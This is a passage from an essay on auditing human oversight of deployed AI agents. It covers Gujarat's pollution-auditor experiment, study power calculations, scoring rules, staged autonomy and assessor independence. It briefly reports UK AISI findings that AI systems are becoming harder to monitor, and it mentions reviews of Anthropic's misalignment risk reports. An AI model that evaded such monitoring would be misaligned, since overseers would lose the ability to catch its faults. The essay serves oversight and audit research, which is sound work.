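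The visit itself may have a larger but brief effect. PSNet's *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (2018) summarizes a study by Barnett, Olenski and Jena of 1,984 hospitals. Patients admitted during a visit were less likely to die within 30 days than those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Mortality returned to its earlier level once the surveyors left. Staff were probably more careful while someone was watching, which is another reason for the insurer to plant cases all year.

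### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The researchers in all of these studies accepted the auditors' work without testing it. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether auditors were telling the truth and what would happen if they had better reasons to.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the regulator. Auditors need technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator can ban auditors who file false reports. But the plant chooses and pays the auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while taking the measurements properly would have cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant,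 so many auditors evidently didn't take them all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants over two years. They made four changes:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
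2. **Payment from a common pool.** Auditors got a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to do the work and make a small profit, and none of it came from the plant.
3. **Repeat measurement.** Engineering colleges that never audited these plants went back, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days later.
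4. **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants in the old system, where auditors did not expect it. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the legal limit for particulates (fine dust from boiler chimneys), but 59 percent exceeded it in the repeat measurements. About 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limits.

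The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported more violations in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting remained. In the new system, 39 percent of the particulate readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the repeat readings.

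The plants in the new system then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audit, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the four economists' research center, reports this as a 28 percent reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to be statistically significant. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also raised the estimate. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine.

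The experiment tested the four changes together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay mattered. Duflo and colleagues also think the changes depend on one another. Repeat measurements, for example, do little good if a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win clients.

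A second experiment in the same state doubled government inspections from about two per plant each year to four. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the study's funder, gives preliminary results. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

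### What this means for AI audits

The experiment gives strong reasons to worry about AI audits, because companies also choose and pay their certification bodies, SOC 2 auditors and, in many cases, AI auditors. Rules about auditors' competence, such as those in ISO/IEC 42006, don't solve this problem, since Gujarat had similar rules. But the Gujarat system was unusually corrupt, and an international accounting firm has more reputation to lose than a small laboratory that sells cheap reports, so it would be wrong to assume that 29 percent of AI audit findings are false.

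The main lesson from Gujarat applies only when a second person can repeat the measurement. That is possible for pollution, detection rates and time to containment, but not for a claim such as "the oversight policy is adequate." Repeat checks would therefore do much less to improve an AI audit that reports only whether documents and procedures exist.

For audits that do report measurements, the four changes could work much as they did in Gujarat. Suppose an association of insurers collects a fee from each member, assigns auditors by lottery and has a second team repeat one audit in five. An auditor reports that a company's reviewers caught 54 of 60 planted mistakes. The second team plants 60 different mistakes of the same kinds, and the reviewers catch 42. If the detection rate had stayed the same, a gap that large would arise only about 1 percent of the time. One such gap could have an innocent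 cause, such as a change of staff, but an auditor with several should lose work.

Lam and colleagues at BABL AI prefer to have the company test its own system and the auditor examine the evidence. They argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may be unable to judge them impartially. Their method saves auditors time, but the result depends on the company's honesty. Having a second team repeat a random sample of the company's tests would keep most of the time savings and make it risky for the company to report false results.

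A buyer who can't change how auditors are paid can still look for two of the warning signs from Gujarat:

- **A price below the cost of the work.** Checking 3,000 of the insurer's unreviewed actions takes 200 hours. An auditor who offers a whole audit for the price of 40 hours can't be planning to do that.
- **Results just above the pass mark.** If customers demand a detection rate of 85 percent, which is 51 out of 60, and half of an auditor's clients score exactly 51 or 52, someone should repeat those tests.

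Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors with plants, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence the choice.

### A study of AI deployers

Researchers could directly test the predictive validity of an AI assessment with a study designed to separate the three explanations. A regulator could recruit deployers and give each the same assessment, with planted mistakes, an unannounced stop drill and a restore test. A random half would get their results at once. The other half would get theirs a year later, unless the assessors found a fault likely to hurt someone soon.

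The researchers compare deployers that did well on the assessment with deployers that did badly, using only those that don't know their results. If the ones that did well have fewer incidents, the assessment predicts safety, and feedback from the assessors can't explain the difference. Comparing deployers that got their results with those that didn't shows whether feedback reduces incidents.

To deal with differences in reporting, the researchers define an incident in advance, for example as any agent fault that affects at least 50 customers or costs them more than €10,000 in total. Without knowing how each deployer scored, they look for incidents themselves in its complaints, reversed payments and a random sample of agent actions. They also record how many actions the agents took.

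How many deployers would this take? Suppose 10 percent of the deployers with bad results have an incident within a year, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rate half as high among those with good results. The usual formula for the number in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is 0.10 and *p*₂ is 0.05. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is about 430 deployers in each group, or 860 in total. This covers only the deployers that wait for their results, and the other half of the study would need about as many again.

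The number changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Situation | Deployers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Rate falls from 10% to 5%, researchers find every incident | 430 |
| Same, but the study lasts two years | 220 |
| Same as the first row, but researchers find only half the incidents | 900 |
| Rate falls from 10% to 8% (the 20% reduction estimated for OHSAS 18001) | 3,200 |
| Rate falls from 10% to 9.05% (the 9.5% reduction estimated for California's inspections) | 15,000 |

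Effects in other fields were mostly far smaller than a halving, so a study with 430 deployers in each group could easily miss a real benefit. If it found no difference, that would not show that assessments are useless.

A simpler study of existing certificates would also be limited by the number of certified deployers. If only 200 took part, the researchers would need about 1,100 uncertified deployers to detect a halving. With fewer than about 150 certified deployers, a one-year study could not detect a halving, however many uncertified deployers took part. If the researchers instead gave out free certification audits by lottery, some companies would ignore the lottery result, as happened with the US inspections. If 80 percent of winners and 24 percent of losers got an audit, as they did there, the study would need almost 1,400 deployers in each group.

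A cheaper first step is to test whether certified companies are better at oversight, without waiting for incidents. Researchers could plant 60 mistakes at each company in a certified group and an uncertified group of deployers, then compare detection rates. If those rates typically vary by about 15 percentage points between companies, around 40 deployers in each group would be enough to detect a ten-point difference. The study could be finished within months. It wouldn't prove that a higher detection rate leads to fewer incidents, but if certified companies caught no more mistakes than the others, buyers would have little reason to treat the certificate as evidence of good review.

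Companies that sell insurance against AI failures could use their own records to start studying whether audits and certificates predict safe deployment. They can ask about a customer's oversight before selling a policy, and they see the claims that follow. Their data would omit applicants they turned down and losses too small to claim for. But customers have to report incidents to be paid, which removes one of the main obstacles to studying those incidents.

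## Turning the measurements into a decision

After the tests, someone has to decide what the agents may do. The hypothetical insurer's managers would probably like a single number, which an assessor can easily produce.

### Combining the results

Suppose the assessor converts the insurer's results into scores out of 100:

| Element | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | 95% of reviews begin within 10 minutes | 95 |
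| Detection | Reviewers catch 70% of planted mistakes | 70 |
| Containment | 90 minutes, twice the 45-minute target | 50 |
| Rollback | Staff or software can undo 2,160 of 2,250 suspect actions | 96 |
| Accountability | 17 of 20 actions lead to a named person who still works there | 85 |

A fault shared by all 60 agents would leave 90 actions that nobody can undo, even though the average score of 79 looks respectable. The table reflects those actions only in its best score, which is four points short of the maximum.

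A weighted score gives some elements more influence than others. Someone worried about irreversible harm might weight rollback at 40 percent and the other four elements at 15 percent each. The score then rises to 83 because rollback has the highest score of the five.

The choice of measures makes an even larger difference. Only four of the 20 actions led to someone who could stop the agent without permission, and reviewers catch 36 percent of bad actions when the total includes those they never see. If the table used these two figures, the average would be 59.

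The assessor could instead set a minimum for each essential element and let the weakest one limit what the agents may do. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes such a rule for high-risk AI. A system is scored on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and must reach the minimum on all five. The proposal allows weighted scores for low-risk administrative uses, and leaves each jurisdiction and field to set the minimums.

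This rule still depends on choosing the right measures, because the insurer would pass with a minimum of 50 for every element. The assessor should instead measure how many irreversible actions can take effect before staff stop a shared fault. If the insurer sets the limit at 10 and the result is 90, it fails, however short its review queue is.

For safety-critical uses, Saparning also requires the lower end of each score's confidence interval to reach the minimum. The insurer's detection rate of 70 percent is above a minimum of 65, but it would fail because its interval starts at 58. If the true rate is 70 percent, the insurer would need about 350 planted cases to pass, rather than 60. Setting several minimums also makes an adequate company more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 10 percent chance of failing each of five independent tests, it has a 41 percent chance of failing at least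 one.

An element is essential only if nothing else can make up for a weakness in it. A containment time of 90 minutes is much less serious if every irreversible action waits two hours before it takes effect. An average is still useful for tracking one company's progress from quarter to quarter, as long as nobody uses it to grant permissions.

### The insurer's options

A shared fault produces 25 suspect actions a minute at the insurer, and 4 percent of them are irreversible. Each minute of delay therefore costs one irreversible action. Suppose that 60 of the 90 are payments and 30 are letters or documents with personal data, and that reviewers already approve half of the 90 beforehand. The options compare like this (all figures are invented):

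| Option | Irreversible actions in the next such fault | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 90 | None |
| Also review the half that nobody approves now | About 59 | Three more reviewers |
| Cap each agent at 15 actions an hour | 54 | 40% less work from the agents |
| Add one reviewer and keep the same rules | 90 | One more reviewer |
| Notice the fault 25 minutes sooner and let owners stop agents without permission | 53 | Better alerts, some needless stops |
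| Withdraw permission to send personal data | 60 | Staff send 160 items a day, about 13 hours' work |
| Hold every payment for two hours | 30 | Customers wait longer |

Adding a reviewer cuts the average wait from 2.4 minutes to less than a minute but doesn't change which actions people see. It would help only if reviewers used the extra time to review each action more carefully, and a second seeded test could show whether they do.

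The option of reviewing more actions needs a full calculation, because it sounds the most responsible and costs the most:

1. **Volume.** The agents take 480 irreversible actions a day. Reviewing the other 240 adds 30 cases an hour, for a total of 105.
2. **Reviewers.** One reviewer finishes 15 cases an hour, so seven would have no time to spare. Eight would keep the average wait at 2.5 minutes, but each would spend 52.5 minutes of every hour on cases. Nine would spend about 47 minutes.
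3. **Cost.** At €60,000 a year each, three extra reviewers cost €180,000, or €3 for each of the 60,000 extra reviews.
4. **False alarms.** Reviewers wrongly reject 1.6 percent of good actions, so about four more customers a day would face a delay.
5. **Harm prevented.** If 0.1 percent of the 60,000 actions are bad, reviewers would stop 42 of 60. If a shared fault strikes every two years and makes all the irreversible actions wrong, they would stop about 16 more a year on average.

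The insurer would pay about €3,100 for each bad action it stopped. If such an action costs €2,000 on average, the extra review isn't worth the money. But if 0.2 percent of the actions are bad, the price falls to about €1,800 and the review is worth it. The insurer would have to check about 8,000 of these actions to tell the two rates apart reasonably well. That would take about 530 hours and cost €16,000, which is little compared with the cost of hiring three people without knowing which rate is right.

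The calculation also uses one detection rate for every kind of mistake. If agents are following last year's policy terms, and reviewers caught only four of the ten planted cases of that kind, reviewers would stop about 18 of the 45 newly reviewed actions in a fault, rather than the 31 the calculation gives.

A better choice would be to hold payments for two hours and have staff send anything with personal data. In a repeat of the 90-minute fault, the only irreversible actions to take effect would be urgent payments exempt from the hold and mistakes that staff pass on themselves. The 13 hours of staff work a day would cost about €100,000 a year. Its weakness is that it relies on a containment time from a single drill. If the next fault takes three hours to contain, about an hour's worth of wrong payments will go out. The insurer should therefore also let owners stop their own agents, which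 costs little and saves 12 minutes.

### Granting autonomy in steps

The insurer gave its agents all their powers at once and is now taking some back. The World Economic Forum's playbook recommends instead that an organization start with work where mistakes are minor and reversible, give the agent few permissions, and set "promotion gates" defining the evidence it needs before the agent may do more. A named risk owner approves each expansion. The person who runs the agent is accountable for its results but doesn't make that decision alone.

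The playbook leaves the numbers to the organization. The insurer's steps might look like this (again with invented figures):

| Step | What the agents may do | Results needed to move up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten agents work on claims, and a person approves every message, payment and refusal | Fewer than 1% of 3,000 proposed actions are wrong, and reviewers catch at least 80% of planted mistakes |
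| 2 | Thirty agents may request documents and pay up to €200 without approval, with a two-hour hold | Three unannounced drills each end within an hour, and a restore test succeeds |
| 3 | Sixty agents may pay up to €1,000 without approval | To stay at this step, the insurer repeats and passes all the tests every quarter |

Ten agents at step 1 would need about 600 approvals a day, which is what the six reviewers handle now. With a detection rate of 70 percent, the insurer wouldn't yet qualify for step 2, but its agents already have the powers of step 3.

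The gates should depend on whether reviewers catch planted mistakes rather than on how rarely they reject something, since rejections also fall when reviewers stop reading. Success at one step is limited evidence about the next, since a €1,000 payment attracts more fraud than a €200 one.

The insurer should decide in advance which results would move the agents *down* a step. Once a manager has promised the board savings from 60 agents, a proposal to return to 30 will meet resistance, and a rule written earlier is harder to argue with.

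### When to assess again

A decision holds only for the agents and staff that the assessor tested. The playbook calls for a new authorization when the agent's scope, context, tools or authority changes, when its behavior drifts, or after an incident. The insurer should add higher volume and staff turnover to these triggers, because they can weaken oversight even when the agents stay the same.

| Change | When it counts | What to repeat |
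|---|---|---|
| New model | Always | Past claims with known answers at once, then seeded tests of reviewers and monitors |
| New permission or tool | Always | An attempt to undo the new action, and a stop drill that includes it |
| Higher volume | 10% above the level at the last assessment | The queue calculation, and a seeded test in a busy week |
| Staff turnover | Two of the six reviewers leave, or any agent's owner does | Seeded tests or the tracing test |
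| Incident | Any harm to a customer, or a near-miss that nobody noticed in time | The test that should have revealed the problem |

The insurer should compare current volume with the volume at the last assessment rather than with last month's. Four monthly rises of 5 percent compound to an increase of about 22 percent, which is more than six reviewers can handle, although no single month's rise looks alarming.

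A new model may be harder to monitor even if it makes fewer mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests of models before release, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A monitor's score on the old model may therefore not hold for the new one. The insurer could keep the agents one step lower until it has repeated its own tests.

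### Who should do the assessing

No assessor is best on access, skill and independence together. (The last row refers to another company that insures the deployer against losses from its agents.)

| Assessor | Access | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The department that runs the agents | Complete, every day | Knows the agents and the work best | None, since it grades itself |
| Internal audit | Nearly complete, if the board insists | Knows the company, may have to learn about agents | Some, but has the same employer |
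| Paid outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Has seen other companies, may not know this one's work | Depends on who chooses and pays |
| Regulator | Can demand records, within its legal powers | Varies, with few staff for many companies | High |
| Liability insurer | Answers before the sale, claims records afterwards | Knows losses better than software | Loses money if it is too lenient, but wants to sell policies |

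The department should run the frequent tests, because nobody else is there every day. Internal audit can then repeat a sample of them without warning. An outsider is most useful before the agents get powers that could do serious harm. A company can miss a lot when it assesses itself, even if it is trying to find its own faults. Anthropic, for example, overlooked the fourth of its testing incidents until it prepared records for METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search relied on AI agents because there were so many records and it wanted to publish quickly.

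An outside reviewer's judgment depends on what the company lets the reviewer see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to claim a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment. METR had read the internal version of the risk report, and examples missing from the public version changed its view of one of the company's safeguards. An equally skilled reviewer with only the public version could not have reached the same judgment. The three reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" because they saw only that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

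METR later got much more access but could publish less of what it saw. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose this and to state whether its findings depended on redacted material. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows how much the wording of a public version can matter. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

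Critics doubt that such an evaluator can restrain the company it examines. SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, social ties to AI companies that would disqualify a financial auditor, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has since published criticism, so it is not simply a mouthpiece, but the point about authority still stands. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, but acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. One team member had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic. Unlike a regulator with legal powers, a deployer's auditor may similarly depend on being invited back, even if someone else pays the fee.

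Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing" companies on whether powerful AI might escape human control, because there are no settled methods for measuring this. Most of the insurer's questions are easier to answer, because an assessor who plants a duplicate payment already knows the right answer.

### How companies can game the tests

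A company under pressure to pass can improve its results without improving its oversight, sometimes without intending to deceive anyone. For example, a manager may warn the team about a drill only to avoid disrupting customers.

Staff who know a drill is coming will notice the fault almost at once. A noticing time far shorter than in real incidents, such as two minutes in drills and 50 minutes in the last actual fault, suggests that staff knew about the drills in advance. The assessor can also check whether extra people were on shift or fewer claims were in the queue on the day of a drill.

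A second review of approved actions can show whether the seeded cases were too easy. If reviewers really catch 95 percent of mistakes, 500 approved actions should contain about half an error on average. If the second review finds five, the seeded cases were probably much easier than real ones. Another sign is that reviewers spend 30 seconds on seeded cases and four minutes on everything else.

**Narrow scope.** An assessment, like a certificate, can cover only some of the insurer's agents. This shows up as a gap between the assessment and the insurer's other records, so the assessor should state what share of all agents, payments and recent incidents the assessment covered. The scope can also shrink partway through. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Readers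 need to know about such a change, though it isn't by itself evidence of gaming.

To counter gaming, Saparning lists the required evidence in advance and calculates no score until all of it is there. This makes it harder to leave out an embarrassing test, but someone still has to check that the tests were hard enough.

### A one-page report

Decision-makers may read only one page, so that page should include the doubts as well as the results. It should also state whether any important evidence was withheld. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four AI companies, states that, except where it notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. An assessor who can't make a similar statement should explain why.

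For the invented insurer, the page might contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approved with conditions: hold payments for two hours, have staff send personal data, let owners stop their own agents |
| Result that limits the agents' powers | 90 irreversible actions before containment, against a limit of 10 |
| Scope | 60 agents on the current model; three other accounts that made payments remain unexplained |
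| Detection | 70% of planted mistakes (95% interval 58 to 80%, 60 cases); about 36% of all bad actions |
| Containment | 90 minutes, from one drill, so the usual time could be very different |
| Staffing | Average wait of 2.4 minutes; no stable queue if volume rises by 20% |
| Accountability | 4 of 20 sampled actions led to someone who could stop the agent without permission |
| Least certain assumption | 0.1% of unreviewed actions are bad; at 0.2%, more review may be worth its cost |
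| Not tested | Weekend faults, errors that build up over weeks, the vendor's emergency line |
| Withheld | The vendor's own logs, which could change the finding on containment |
| Assessor | Name, who chose and paid them, and any ties to the insurer or the vendor |
| Valid until | A new model or permission, 10% more volume, the loss of two reviewers or any agent's owner, an incident, or 12 months |
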